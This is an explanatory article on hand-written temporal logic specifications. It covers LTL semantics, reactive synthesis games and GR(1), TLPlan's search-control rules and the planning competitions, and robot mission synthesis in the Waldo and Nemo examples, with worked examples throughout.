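# Hand-written temporal logic specifications for planning: reactive synthesis, shielding and the cost of manual modelling

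## Temporal logic, games against the environment, and what has to be written by hand

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how facts change over time, for example that two traffic lights are never green together, or that a lift eventually comes to every floor where it is called. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and hardware designers and software engineers have since used it to specify what their systems must do. Each formula has an exact meaning, so a computer can test a plan against it or construct a controller that satisfies it. Engineers also use these formulas to constrain planners (programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal) and learning agents (programs that improve their choices by trial and error). However, somebody has to write the formulas and, in most cases, a model of the world in which they must hold.

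### Formulas over a trace

The usual variant is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes a single line of time rather than a tree of possible futures. Its smallest unit is the atomic proposition, a basic fact that is true or false in each state, such as "the client is requesting the bus". A trace is an infinite sequence of states, numbered from 0. LTL takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds temporal operators. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, define them position by position:

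- X φ ("next") is true at a position if φ is true at the following position.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at this position and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at this position or at some later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position from now up to that point.

Suppose r means "there is a request" and g means "there is a grant". A client makes requests at positions 0 and 1 and gets its grant at position 2. The sequence then continues forever with no more requests or grants.

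| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | r | r | g | none |
| X g | false | true | false | false |
| F g | true | true | true | false |
| G ¬r | false | false | true | true |
| r U g | true | true | true | false |

The formula r U g is true at position 2, even though r is false there, because g is already true and r only has to hold before g becomes true. A formula holds on the trace if it is true at position 0, so this trace satisfies F g and r U g and violates X g and G ¬r.

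Real specifications nest the operators. G F g means that F g holds at every position, so g must be true infinitely often. The trace above violates this because it has only one grant. G(r → F g) means that every request eventually gets a grant, which the trace satisfies.

Plans usually end, so they can be specified in LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, which De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The syntax stays the same, but the trace has a last position, where X φ is always false, and G φ requires φ only up to and including that position. On a finite trace, G F g therefore means that g is true at the last position.

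Formulas differ in whether a finite trace can show that they have been violated. Finkbeiner's lecture notes *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* use the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients, with request signals r₁ and r₂ and grant signals g₁ and g₂. The rule G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), that the two clients never hold a grant together, is a safety property. If both grants are on at position 7, the rule has been violated and no continuation can change that. The rule G(r₁ → F g₁), that each request from client 1 is eventually granted, is a liveness property. A request that has gone unanswered for a million steps does not violate it, because the grant may come at the next step. Any finite beginning of a trace can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, so a monitor watching a running system can never detect a violation. An engineer who wants a monitor to catch late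 answers has to write a deadline, such as "within three steps", which turns the rule into a safety property. Many formulas combine safety and liveness. The formula r U g requires that r hold until g arrives, which is safety, and that g does arrive, which is liveness.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis starts from a formula and either constructs a controller that satisfies it or establishes that none exists, whereas verification checks a finished controller against a formula. A "reactive" system exchanges signals with its surroundings indefinitely, unlike a program that reads some input, prints a result and stops.

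Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. Robert McNaughton suggested treating it as an infinite game, and in 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved it in that form by showing how to decide which side wins and how to construct a winning strategy with finite memory. Their specifications were written in a more expressive logic than LTL, for which the running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. According to Finkbeiner, Larry Stockmeyer wrote in 1974 that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed". Synthesis from LTL, which Pnueli and Rosner set out in 1989, has lower complexity. Two earlier attempts with temporal logic had looked for a system by asking only whether some trace satisfies the formula. Pnueli and Rosner insisted that this was not enough, because half of the trace is input, which the controller does not choose.

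Synthesis therefore becomes a game between two players. At each step, a player called the environment picks the inputs, and then a player called the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. Treating the environment, which might be the weather or a client circuit, as an adversary accounts for every possible input sequence. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against all of these sequences, and that strategy is the controller.

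Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, distinguished two ways a specification can fail this test. It may be inconsistent, like g ∧ ¬g, which no trace satisfies, or it may have satisfying traces but require "clairvoyance". For example, G(g ↔ X r) requires a grant exactly when a request will come at the next step. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee one, because the environment picks the next input after seeing the current output.

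When the specification is a safety property, the game is easy to solve by hand. For example, a motor might have four states, cold, warm, hot and burnt, and the specification G ¬burnt. At each step the environment picks a light or heavy load, and then the controller chooses to run or rest.

| State | Light load, run | Light load, rest | Heavy load, run | Heavy load, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | cold | cold | warm | cold |
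| Warm | warm | cold | hot | hot |
| Hot | hot | warm | burnt | burnt |
| Burnt | burnt | burnt | burnt | burnt |

The method starts with all the states that are safe at the moment and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force play out of the set.

1. The starting set is {cold, warm, hot}.
2. In hot, a heavy load leads to burnt whether the motor runs or rests, so hot goes. Warm survives this round, since a heavy load leads from it only to hot, which was still in the set. That leaves {cold, warm}.
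3. Now a heavy load leads from warm to a deleted state, again whatever the controller does. Warm goes too, leaving {cold}.
4. In cold, the controller can answer a heavy load by resting and a light one in either way, and stay cold. Nothing more goes, and the procedure stops.

What remains, {cold}, is the winning region: the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. In symbols, Z₀ is the set of safe states, and Zₖ₊₁ keeps a state of Zₖ if for every input there is an output that leads back into Zₖ. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure always ends, and a careful implementation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The result also tells the controller what to avoid. From cold it must not run under a heavy load, although the warm state that follows would be perfectly harmless in itself. (A shield, which filters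 the actions of a learning agent, can take its list of permitted actions from a winning region in just this way.)

The specification is therefore unrealizable if the motor starts warm, and designers usually remedy this by adding an environment assumption, a formula stating what the environment is taken to do. One such assumption is that two heavy loads never come in a row. The states must now also record the last load, which doubles their number, but the winning region grows a good deal. It now includes warm, because a light load must follow the heavy one that makes the motor hot, and the controller can rest and bring the motor back to warm. It also includes hot if the last load was heavy. These results depend on the assumption, and the motor burns if a second heavy load does arrive.

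Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually starts from a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to each possible next state with a given probability and each step brings a reward. Suppose that in an MDP version of the motor, each load is heavy with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A warm motor whose controller always rests then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of ever burning, whereas the game analysis classes the warm state as lost. An MDP permits finer guarantees, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and the guarantees may not hold if a customer sends ten heavy loads in one morning.

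### GR(1), and what synthesis costs

For full LTL the game is much harder, because the solver must first translate the formula into an automaton on which the game can be played. An automaton is a finite machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it, and for a formula of length n it can need up to about 2ⁿ states. This automaton is in general nondeterministic, meaning that one trace can lead to several states. The game needs each sequence of moves to lead to a single state, so the solver has to make the automaton deterministic. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) identifies McNaughton's 1966 proof that this is always possible as the crucial ingredient of the 1969 solution. Making the automaton deterministic adds a second exponential. With all constants set to one, a formula of length 10 gives 1,024 states, and the bound on the number of states in the deterministic automaton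 has more than 3,000 digits. This is the worst case, but no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth for all formulas, since the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, found the same worst-case complexity for finite traces.

What made synthesis usable for many engineers was a restriction on what they may write. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL in which every specification has the form "if the environment keeps to its assumptions, the system keeps to its guarantees". Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as one formula:

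(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

The letters e and s stand for environment and system. Each side has an initial condition θ, step rules ρ that relate one state to the next, and recurring goals J, each of which must be true infinitely often. In the lift controller of Bloem and colleagues, for example, the proposition bⱼ means that the call button for floor j is on, and fⱼ means that the lift is at floor j.

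| | Environment (buttons) | System (lift) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | All buttons are off | The lift is at floor 1 |
| Step rules | A call stays on until the lift is there: bⱼ ∧ ¬fⱼ → X bⱼ. Then it goes off: bⱼ ∧ fⱼ → X ¬bⱼ | The lift is never at two floors at once, moves at most one floor per step, and goes up only if some button is on |
| Recurring goals | None | For each floor, bⱼ → fⱼ. Also: the lift is at floor 1 or some button is on |

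The goal bⱼ → fⱼ means "no call here, or the lift is here", and it must be true again and again. This ensures that every call brings the lift only because the environment's step rules prevent a call from going away by itself. If that rule were left out, the goal could be met without the lift coming, and nothing in the goal itself would show the mistake.

Reading the arrow in the middle as a plain implication would let a system break its own step rules now if the environment was bound to break an assumption later. Bloem and colleagues therefore solve a stricter version, in which the system must follow its step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own.

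According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), the fragment covers most of a well-known catalogue of LTL specification patterns. Ehlers and Khalimov (2024), in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, give an example that it doesn't cover: a robot must eventually stay in a stable zone for good, written F G inStableZone. A single property like this makes the standard GR(1) algorithm inapplicable, so an engineer who needs it has to switch to a full LTL solver, which is much slower.

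The algorithm extends the deletion procedure for safety games. As Ehlers and Khalimov describe it, on the way to each goal the system may reach the goal and remain in the winning region, get closer to the goal, or wait while some recurring goal of the environment remains unmet. If the system waits forever, the environment has broken an assumption, so the specification still holds. In the motor example, under the assumption that light loads keep coming (GF light), the controller can guarantee both G ¬burnt and GF run by resting the motor during heavy loads and running the cold motor whenever the load is light.

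With m environment goals, n system goals and N states, the solver takes at most on the order of m · n · N² steps, each of which computes the states that can lead into a given set. This bound is polynomial in N, but authors often call GR(1) synthesis "polynomial" without saying in what. The states are all the combinations of truth values, so v propositions give N = 2ᵛ. A lift with ten floors has ten buttons and ten positions, which makes 20 propositions and 1,048,576 states. With its eleven recurring goals, and counting the empty list of environment goals as one, the bound is roughly 12 trillion steps. Each extra proposition doubles the states and quadruples the bound. The bound is therefore no longer doubly exponential, but it is still exponential in the number of propositions, which the person writing the specification controls.

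Actual runs usually stop far short of the bound, and solvers store sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them. The encoding also matters. Only 10,240 of the million states have the lift at exactly one floor, and numbering the floors in binary reduces the number of propositions from 20 to 14. Bloem and colleagues synthesised an arbiter for a bus in the chip designer ARM's AMBA standard, and found that adding one variable to the specification let them solve considerably larger problems. Even so, synthesis took a few seconds for 2 bus masters (the devices that can request the bus), about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. The generated circuit for 10 masters was about a hundred times larger than a hand-made one, whose size hardly depended on the number of masters.

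### What people have to supply

A synthesis tool returns a controller and, in effect, a proof that the controller satisfies the formula. People have to give the tool a specification and either an environment model or assumptions that serve the same purpose. To run the controller on a real system, they also need a labelling function, which maps raw observations to the propositions in the formulas. The proof takes all three as given, so it does not show that any of them is correct.

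A hand-written specification can look reasonable and still omit something the designer wants. Finkbeiner points out that a circuit can satisfy all three of the arbiter's rules (no simultaneous grants, and an answer to each client's requests) by ignoring its inputs and granting the two clients alternate turns. The motor's specification is even weaker, since a controller that rests forever satisfies G ¬burnt. Both controllers are correct because they meet their specifications, even if the designer had something else in mind.

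Bloem and colleagues report that the specification for the AMBA arbiter was hard to write. The standard left many aspects of the arbiter undefined, translating it into formulas was not trivial, and they needed additional signals that are not in the standard. ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version, and it is to the method's credit that people with no training in formal logic could do so. In the experience of Bloem and colleagues, mistakes are also easy to notice, because the specification becomes unrealizable or the resulting system behaves nonsensically, but their cause is difficult to find. A mistake that yields a realizable specification and a plausible controller, however, would produce neither of these signs.

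The environment model enters the proof as the left-hand side of an implication, so once an assumption fails, the implication is true whatever the synthesised system does. Georgescu and colleagues fairly describe the assumptions as prior knowledge or design-time modelling, since they record what a person believed about the environment before the system ran. Stronger assumptions make more specifications realizable, as they did for the warm motor. This can tempt a designer with an unrealizable specification, who can always get a controller by assuming more. In the extreme case, assumptions that contradict each other make the plain implication true of every controller.

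The labelling function is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formulas. Georgescu and colleagues need two for a learning agent. One maps each state of the MDP to values of the environment's propositions, and the other maps each action to values of the system's propositions. In a hardware specification, the propositions are wires and the mapping is close to trivial. For a motor, somebody has to decide at what temperature "cold" ends and then rely on a thermometer. If the thermometer reads ten degrees low, the controller may classify a warm motor as cold. It then follows the winning strategy by resting under a heavy load, but the motor still goes from warm to hot.

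## TLPlan: temporal rules that prune a planner's search

Unlike the synthesis games above, a classical planning problem has no opponent, and only the planner's actions change the state. The planner gets a fully known initial state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and it must find a finite sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This is hard because there are so many possible sequences. Ten toy blocks can stand on a table in about 59 million arrangements, and each further block multiplies that number by more than ten.

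*Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) describes TLPlan, a planner guided by a search control rule, which is a temporal logic formula about what a sensible plan looks like. TLPlan searches forward from the initial state, trying every possible action in each state it reaches and discarding any partial plan that already violates the rule. The user writes both the rule and the action model by hand. TLPlan needs no labelling function, because each state is already a list of the facts true in it.

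### Progression

TLPlan labels each state with the formula that the plan must satisfy from that state onwards, and updates the label one step at a time. This avoids rechecking every partial plan from its first state. Bacchus and Kabanza call the update progression. Progress(φ, s) is the formula that must hold from the next state onwards if φ is to hold from state s onwards.

| Formula | Its progression through state s |
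|---|---|
| an atom p | TRUE if p is true in s, otherwise FALSE |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | Progress(φ, s) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | Progress(ψ, s) ∨ (Progress(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

For ¬, ∧ and ∨, the planner progresses the parts separately and simplifies the result, so that FALSE ∧ φ becomes FALSE and TRUE ∧ φ becomes φ. A formula that begins "for every clear block x" turns into a conjunction with one part for each block that is clear in s.

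In a state where r is true and g is false, the formula r U g from the request-and-grant example progresses to FALSE ∨ (TRUE ∧ (r U g)), which simplifies to r U g. If g is true, the formula progresses to TRUE, and if neither r nor g is true, it progresses to FALSE.

Bacchus and Kabanza turn a finite plan into an infinite trace by repeating its last state forever. They prove that φ holds at one position of a trace exactly when its progression holds at the next. If the progressed formula becomes FALSE, no continuation can satisfy the original formula, so TLPlan can safely drop the partial plan and all its extensions.

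The converse does not hold, since a partial plan may have no extension that satisfies the formula even though its label has not become false. The formula F p progresses to itself while p is false, even if an earlier action has burnt the fuel needed to make p true. Monitors have the same difficulty with liveness properties, so the rules that prune well are mostly safety properties about the current state and the next one. A theorem prover could detect some of these dead ends, but it would need much more computation than progression, which takes time proportional to the formula's length for quantifier-free formulas.

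### A three-block problem

In the blocks world, a robot hand moves one block at a time. It can pick up a clear block (one with nothing on top) from the table, put it down, stack it on another clear block or unstack it. Suppose B is on C and A is alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

The tower of B and C is already right, and taking it apart would be a waste. Bacchus and Kabanza define goodtower(x) to be true when x is clear and neither x nor anything below it conflicts with the goal. Evaluating this requires looking up the goal as well as the current state, and they add an operator to the logic for that purpose. Their first rule for the blocks world is then:

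G (for every clear block x: goodtower(x) → X (clear(x) ∨ some y is on x and goodtower(y)))

The top of a good tower must therefore either still be clear at the next step or have a block on it that continues the good tower. The rule is G K, where K is everything inside the outer brackets. The search then runs as follows.

1. In the initial state, A and B are clear. A is not a good tower, because the goal puts it on B, so its part of K progresses to TRUE. B is the top of a good tower. The label for the next states is therefore (clear(B) ∨ some y is on B and goodtower(y)) ∧ G K.
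2. One possible action is to unstack B from C. The hand now holds B, which no longer counts as clear, and nothing is on it. The first part of the label becomes FALSE, and so does the whole. TLPlan cuts the branch here, and with it every plan that starts by lifting B.
3. The other possible action is to pick up A. B is still clear, so the first part becomes TRUE, and K produces the same requirement for the next state.
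4. From there the hand can put A back, which only restores the initial state, or stack it on B, which reaches the goal. TLPlan tests for the goal before it progresses the label, so it returns the two-step plan at once.

Three blocks and a hand have 22 possible states, and this search generates four of them. A problem this small needs no pruning, but for larger ones Bacchus and Kabanza add two clauses. One forbids putting a block on a tower that must later be dismantled, and the other forbids picking up a block from the table before its destination is ready. With all three clauses, TLPlan solved random problems with 100 blocks in about eight minutes on a 200 MHz computer. The best planners without such rules reached their limit at 11 or 12 blocks. TLPlan never backtracked, and its plans were at most twice as long as the shortest ones.

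None of these clauses refers to how the planner works. Bacchus and Kabanza contrast them with the 11 blocks-world rules of PRODIGY, an older planner. Some of those rules refer to the goal PRODIGY is currently working on or the way it binds variables, so writing them required knowledge of PRODIGY as well as of blocks. Even with these rules, PRODIGY solved only four of ten problems with nine blocks, and no larger ones.

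### What a wrong rule costs

TLPlan applies an action only when its preconditions hold and returns a plan only when the last state satisfies the goal, regardless of the rule. A bad rule therefore cannot produce a plan that is incorrect according to the action model, but it can make the planner miss solutions. This cannot happen if every solvable problem has at least one solution that satisfies the rule. Bacchus and Kabanza state this condition and leave it to the user to ensure that it holds.

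The tower rule breaks this condition if the table is small. Suppose the table has room for three towers, A and B stand alone on it, D stands on C, and the goal is to have D on the table. Four actions are enough: pick up A, stack it on B, unstack D, and put it down in the free place. But the goal does not mention A or B, so both count as good towers and the rule forbids lifting either. The hand may lift D but then has nowhere to put it, because the table is full and D would spoil any tower it was placed on. TLPlan would report failure, as it would for a problem with no solution.

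Bacchus and Kabanza ran TLPlan in a world with only three places on the table, and they redefined a good tower so that one occupying a place needed by another block no longer counts as good. A less serious mistake in a rule might remove only the shortest plans, and a rule that is too weak just leaves the search slow. Errors in the action model are worse, because the planner can return a plan that fails when someone carries it out.

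### The competitions of 2000 and 2002

Bacchus and Kabanza wrote TLPlan's rules themselves and chose the planners they compared it with. The International Planning Competition, first held in 1998, in which planners from many groups solve the same problems, provided a more independent test. The 2000 competition had one track for fully automatic planners, which received only the action model, and another for planners that teams could give extra knowledge about each domain.

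Bacchus organised that competition and kept TLPlan out of it to avoid a conflict of interest. *The Role of Logic in Planning* (Bacchus, 2000) reports that the prize in the hand-tailored track went to TALplanner, a Linköping University system that uses TLPlan's method with faster formula checking. According to *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*, a web page by the university's WITAS Project, TALplanner solved problems with 500 blocks in little more than a second. It also planned the movements of a lift for up to 60 items, usually in under a second, while the automatic planner PropPlan needed 1,000 seconds for 20.

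The most useful figures on that page are for another planner, System R, which entered both tracks. Without added knowledge, it took 1,000 seconds to solve a 50-block problem, and no other automatic planner scaled up so consistently. With added knowledge, it solved a 500-block problem in a minute and a half. Because both results come from the same planner, the gain is easier to credit to the knowledge than in a comparison between TALplanner and a different planner. In FreeCell, a solitaire card game, however, all the hand-tailored planners that took part failed some problems or produced very long plans.

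TLPlan competed in 2002, when three of the fourteen planners used hand-coded knowledge. *SHOP2* (2011) reports that, of 904 problems, SHOP2 solved 899, TLPlan solved 894 and TALplanner, which did not handle numeric domains, solved 610. SHOP2 uses hand-written recipes for breaking tasks into smaller ones, not temporal logic, so its result supports hand-written knowledge in general rather than TLPlan's temporal rules. All three planners were generally much faster than most of the automatic ones. Their totals cannot be fairly compared with those of the automatic planners, however, because the automatic planners had only 508 problems available to them, as Long and Fox (2011) explain in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*. An automatic planner that solved all 508 would still have finished behind TALplanner.

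The competitions measured how much the rules sped up planning, but not the effort of devising and encoding them. Long and Fox, who organised the 2002 competition, had wanted to measure that effort too but found no useful way to do it. Teams received the problems over two months and had to study each domain, guess at rules and test them in intense sessions. In *The Hand-coded Planners*, Long (2003) considers a fixed time limit but points out that a large or experienced team would get more done in the same time.

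### Whose expertise?

One objection to these results is that the planner gets credit for its author's expertise. A person who writes "never take apart a good tower" has already solved much of the blocks world, and the planner only fills in the details. Bacchus accepted much of this objection. He called the results of the two tracks incomparable and thought it unfair to compare TALplanner's speed directly with that of the automatic planners.

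One reply is that automatic planners also depend on human knowledge, because people write their action models. Bacchus and Kabanza regard control rules as more knowledge of the same kind and see no reason to withhold it from a planner. *A Call for Knowledge-Based Planning* (Wilkins and desJardins, 2001) likewise describes an approach that uses whatever domain knowledge is available. This is a good argument for using control rules in practice, but it does not make it fairer to compare planners that were given different amounts of knowledge.

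Bacchus and Kabanza also argue that the rules take little effort to write. Fourth-year undergraduates, most of them in their first course on AI, wrote effective ones for their class projects. One student built a car-pool planner whose rules removed over 80 per cent of the states generated during search, and it found plans of about 50 steps in about a minute. Ideas also carry over between domains. For example, "don't drive to a place where there is nothing to do" works for parcels, briefcases and passengers. Each new clause leaves the pruning of the earlier ones intact, so a user can watch the search, add a clause against any behaviour that looks silly, and stop when the planner is fast enough.

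This evidence is anecdotal, as Bacchus and Kabanza say themselves. The rules can also be long: the strategy for the logistics domain, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, takes four sentences of English, but its formulas and auxiliary definitions fill about three pages. The fuller strategy for the small table is longer still, and Bacchus and Kabanza concede that it is moving towards a program for that one domain. The ideas seem more reusable than the formulas. Even so, an author writes the rules once per domain and they help the planner on every problem, so a company that plans deliveries daily could quickly make up the time spent writing three pages. For a single problem, an automatic planner may well take less work, especially as those planners were improving fast. Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, reports systems orders of magnitude faster than those of 1998,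 which were the main planners compared with TLPlan in its experiments.

### From search advice to constraints and learned rules

Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long later added temporal formulas to PDDL, the language in which the competitions state their problems. Their version, PDDL3, was designed for the 2006 competition and has trajectory constraints such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "within" a deadline. These look like TLPlan's rules but are part of the problem itself, so a plan that violates a hard constraint is not a solution even if it reaches the goal. A user can also mark a constraint as a preference, which a plan may violate at a penalty. A PDDL3 constraint that is too weak admits plans that its author meant to exclude, whereas a TLPlan rule that is too weak makes the search take longer.

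Researchers have also tried to avoid writing control rules by hand. PRODIGY's designers intended its rules to be learned automatically, but Bacchus and Kabanza judged in 2000 that learning algorithms could not yet produce really effective rules. Bacchus thought that a program could derive much of TALplanner's control knowledge from the action model before planning starts. In 2011 Tomás de la Rosa and Sheila McIlraith used machine learning to derive control rules for TLPlan from solved example problems.

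Language models now supply similar guidance in other forms. In one variant of the system in *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), a model proposes an action at each decision step of a planner's search, so each of these steps needs another model call, whereas a control rule is written once. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) is closer to TLPlan because its models write programs that serve as policies for a planning domain. Language models also translate written policies into temporal formulas for agents that call tools, where a wrong formula can let a harmful action through. If a language model wrote search rules for TLPlan, the planner would still check every plan against its action model, so the main risk would be that a wrong rule prunes solutions. A user could test for this by running small problems with and without the rule and comparing which ones the planner solves.

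## Robot missions synthesised from complete specifications

TLPlan can tolerate a bad search rule because it still checks each plan against an action model and a goal. Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas build robot controllers from temporal formulas alone, with no separate action model or goal. The formulas specify where the robot can move, which sensor readings it can receive and what it must achieve, and a GR(1) solver turns them into the controller that runs the robot.

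*Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) presented the method for robots whose only action is to move. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), by the same researchers, added actions such as switching on a camera. Their earlier planners also used temporal logic, but the resulting robots behaved the same way whatever happened around them. The newer robots react to their surroundings, so one searching a building takes a different route depending on where it finds the person, and every route satisfies the same formula.

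### From a floor plan to propositions

The method models the robot as a point that can move in any direction on a floor plan. The designer divides the plan into convex polygons that don't overlap, called regions, and each region gets a proposition that is true while the robot is inside it. Each sensor and each action that the robot can switch on or off also gets a proposition.

Sensors therefore have to produce yes-or-no outputs. A thermometer can do this with a threshold, but a camera needs vision software to detect whether the person is in the picture. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that the sensors are always right and the map is complete or, in the terms used earlier, that the labelling function is perfect. They leave relaxing the assumption about sensors to future work.

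The environment controls the sensor propositions, and the robot controls the others. Because the environment moves first at each step, the robot's step rules may refer to the next sensor reading as well as the current one.

### A specification for four rooms

In the example that gave the 2007 paper its title, four rooms are numbered in order around a ring, and each opens onto the two next to it. The robot starts in room 1. It must look for Waldo in rooms 2 and 4, stay where it is if it finds him, and otherwise keep looking. The proposition s means that the sensor has detected Waldo, and r₁ to r₄ give the robot's room. The complete specification follows.

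| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, initial condition | ¬s | The robot does not see Waldo at the start |
| Environment, step rules | G((¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₄) → (X s ↔ s)) | The reading can change only while the robot is in room 2 or 4 |
| | G(s → X s) | Once the robot has seen Waldo, he stays there |
| Environment, recurring goal | GF TRUE | No requirement |
| Robot, initial condition | r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₄ | The robot is in room 1 |
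| Robot, step rules for movement | G(r₁ → (X r₁ ∨ X r₂ ∨ X r₄)) | From room 1 it can stay or go to room 2 or 4 |
| | G(r₂ → (X r₁ ∨ X r₂ ∨ X r₃)) | Likewise for room 2 |
| | G(r₃ → (X r₂ ∨ X r₃ ∨ X r₄)) | Likewise for room 3 |
| | G(r₄ → (X r₁ ∨ X r₃ ∨ X r₄)) | Likewise for room 4 |
| Robot, step rule for location | G X((r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₄) ∨ (¬r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₄) ∨ (¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ ∧ r₃ ∧ ¬r₄) ∨ (¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ r₄)) | It is always in exactly one room |
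| Robot, step rules for the task | G((r₂ ∧ X s) → X r₂) | If it sees Waldo in room 2, it stays |
| | G((r₄ ∧ X s) → X r₄) | If it sees Waldo in room 4, it stays |
| Robot, recurring goals | GF(r₂ ∨ s) | It keeps visiting room 2 unless it has found him |
| | GF(r₄ ∨ s) | It keeps visiting room 4 unless it has found him |

That makes 14 formulas: two initial conditions, nine step rules (two for the environment and seven for the robot) and three recurring goals. A program can generate the five rules about movement and location from the floor plan, and GF TRUE is only a placeholder, so a person has to write the other eight.

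In a similar example from the 2009 paper, a robot searches four of twelve regions for Nemo and films him when it finds him. By the same count, the specification has 23 formulas. Thirteen come from the floor plan and a person writes nine, only one more than in the four-room example. The number of formulas a person must write depends mainly on the task and the assumptions, and much less on the size of the building.

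For simplicity, Kress-Gazit and colleagues added the rule that Waldo stays put. If he wanders off, the reading changes from true to false, which the rule forbids, and the controller has no move for that case. The Nemo specification omits the rule, so Nemo may disappear at any time, and the robot then turns off its camera and resumes the search.

### The three nested fixpoints

Kress-Gazit and her colleagues solved these specifications using an algorithm and code by Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar. The algorithm computes two kinds of fixpoint. To compute a greatest fixpoint, written ν, it starts with a full set of states and removes states until nothing changes, as the deletion procedure for the overheating motor did. To compute a least fixpoint, written μ, it starts with the empty set and adds states until nothing changes.

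Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the robot can get into S in one step, whatever permitted sensor reading comes next. For the robot's recurring goal number j, the algorithm computes

Zⱼ = μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (Jⱼˢ ∩ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Jᵢᵉ ∩ Pre(X)) ]

Here Jⱼˢ is the set of states where that goal is met, ¬Jᵢᵉ is the set where recurring goal i of the environment is unmet, and goal 1 follows the last goal. The outermost greatest fixpoint starts with every Zⱼ containing all states and recomputes these sets until none shrinks.

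The terms in the square brackets cover, from left to right, the robot reaching a goal, getting closer to it, and waiting for the environment. The outer fixpoint ensures that the robot can keep meeting its goals forever. The middle one works outwards from the current goal in layers, so that each move to a lower layer is progress. The inner one collects the states in which the robot can safely wait.

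The four-room problem has eight states, since Waldo may be seen or unseen in each of four rooms. For the goal GF(r₂ ∨ s), the middle fixpoint grows like this:

1. The first layer contains the five states where r₂ ∨ s is already true. These are room 2 with Waldo unseen, and all four rooms with Waldo seen.
2. The second layer adds rooms 1 and 3 with Waldo unseen, because the robot can go from either one to room 2.
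3. The third layer adds room 4 with Waldo unseen. If the sensor now detects him, the robot stays and is in the first layer. If not, the robot can go to room 1 or 3, which is in the second.

All eight states are now in the set. The calculation for room 4 is the same with the rooms exchanged, so the outer fixpoint removes no states and stops after one round. The specification is realizable, and the layers define a strategy in which the robot always moves to a lower layer and switches to the other goal when the current one is met.

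If room 4 had a one-way door, the robot could enter it but never leave. When the solver checks the goal for room 2, it deletes the state "room 4, Waldo unseen", because Waldo may never appear and the robot would then be stuck. Entering room 4 without having seen him therefore no longer leads to a state from which the robot can pursue the goal for room 2. The solver then deletes the remaining three unseen states, including the initial state, and reports that the specification is unrealizable.

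The inner fixpoint has no effect in this example because the environment's only goal, TRUE, is always met. It would matter if people could close the door to room 4. If the specification then assumed that the door is open infinitely often, the robot could wait outside whenever it was closed.

### From the automaton to a moving robot

The solver returns an automaton in which each state specifies a region and a set of active actions, and each transition is labelled with a sensor reading. In the Waldo example, the automaton sends the robot to search room 2 and then room 4, though starting with room 4 would also be correct.

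The automaton moves from room 1 to room 2 in one step, but a real robot has to drive there. Kress-Gazit and colleagues attach a small motion controller to each transition, using a design by David Conner, Alfred Rizzi and Howie Choset. The controller maps the room's polygon onto a disk, solves Laplace's equation there to get a smooth potential, and maps the result back to the polygon. The robot follows the slope of the potential until it leaves through the correct side. This works from every starting point in the room and never takes the robot through a third room, so the proof about the automaton also applies to the robot's physical path.

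Other robots need different controllers with the same property. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite existing ones for vehicles that steer like cars but acknowledge that a suitable abstraction is harder to obtain for robots with complex nonlinear dynamics.

The 2007 robots read their sensors only on entering a region. By 2009 the robot read them continuously and could change direction halfway across a room. The program that runs the automaton stops with an error if the robot is in neither the automaton's current region nor the next one, as would happen if somebody carried it elsewhere. A sensor reading that violates the assumptions is likely to stop the robot as well. For instance, the Nemo automaton has no transition for seeing Nemo in region 9, where the assumptions rule him out.

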